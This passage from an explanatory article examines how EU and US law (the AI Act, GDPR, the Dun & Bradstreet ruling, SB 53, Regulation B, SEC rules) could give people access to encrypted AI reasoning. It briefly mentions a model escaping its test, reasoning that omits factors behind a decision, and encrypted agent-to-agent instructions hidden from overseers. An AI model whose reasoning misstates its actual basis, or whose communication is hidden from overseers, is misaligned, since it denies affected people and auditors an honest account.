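The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Hardwareluxx reports that experts lean towards this view, while a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the European market. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires makers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have the least access to reasoning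 from before release, which is also when outside evaluators do most of their work.

### When a person asks for the reasons

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately gives people subject to an automated decision with serious effects the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how this right applies when a company says the logic is a trade secret.

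The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had reached this result.

The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's. The ruling also bars national laws that deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

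This could be a model for hidden reasoning. Suppose the bank's credit agent recommends refusing a loan, and the loan officer simply follows it. The applicant asks why, but OpenAI objects to releasing the reasoning because a competitor could train on it. A data protection authority could read the decrypted text in private and decide how much the applicant should learn.

The analogy is clearly weaker here because Dun & Bradstreet could hand over its own method, while the applicant's claim is against a bank that can't read the reasoning. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring a company that processes data on another's behalf to help the other company answer such requests. If OpenAI has that role, the bank could send back the encrypted block and ask for the contents. Reasoning about the applicant's finances is probably also her personal data, which would give her a further claim to an intelligible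 copy.

The court also asked for less than raw reasoning. It said a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be a good enough explanation, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. It suggested a company might instead show how different data would have changed the result. The bank could do that without decrypting anything, by rerunning the application with a higher income or fewer debts. Such a test might also be more accurate than the model's reasoning, which can omit factors that influenced the result.

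The ruling would not help most people affected by encrypted state. A developer whose subagent deleted the wrong file isn't the subject of an automated decision about a person, and neither is an auditor or a company that suspects it has paid for too many tokens. They would need a similar rule in contract law or the AI Act, requiring a provider that claims secrecy to show the text to a neutral reader. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, but only the person affected can claim it, and the claim is against the deployer.

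### How American rules differ

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report describing the role of outside evaluators. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. The law doesn't require outside evaluation or authorize officials to test models.

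SB 53 also handles trade secrets differently than the European court does. A developer can redact them from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. No authority automatically reads the redacted passages to judge whether the secrecy is justified.

For the bank, older financial rules matter more. Under Regulation B, an American lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision and keep the recorded information it used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months. A court might decide that this information includes the credit agent's written reasoning, though regulators wrote the rule with credit reports and file notes in mind.

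Brokers face a more explicit requirement under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, which makes them preserve business communications for years and be able to produce electronic records in a human-readable format. An encrypted instruction from one AI agent to another would fail that requirement if it counted as a business communication, but it is unclear whether it does. Vaughan reports that FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in 2026 that the multi-step reasoning of AI agents can make decisions hard to trace.
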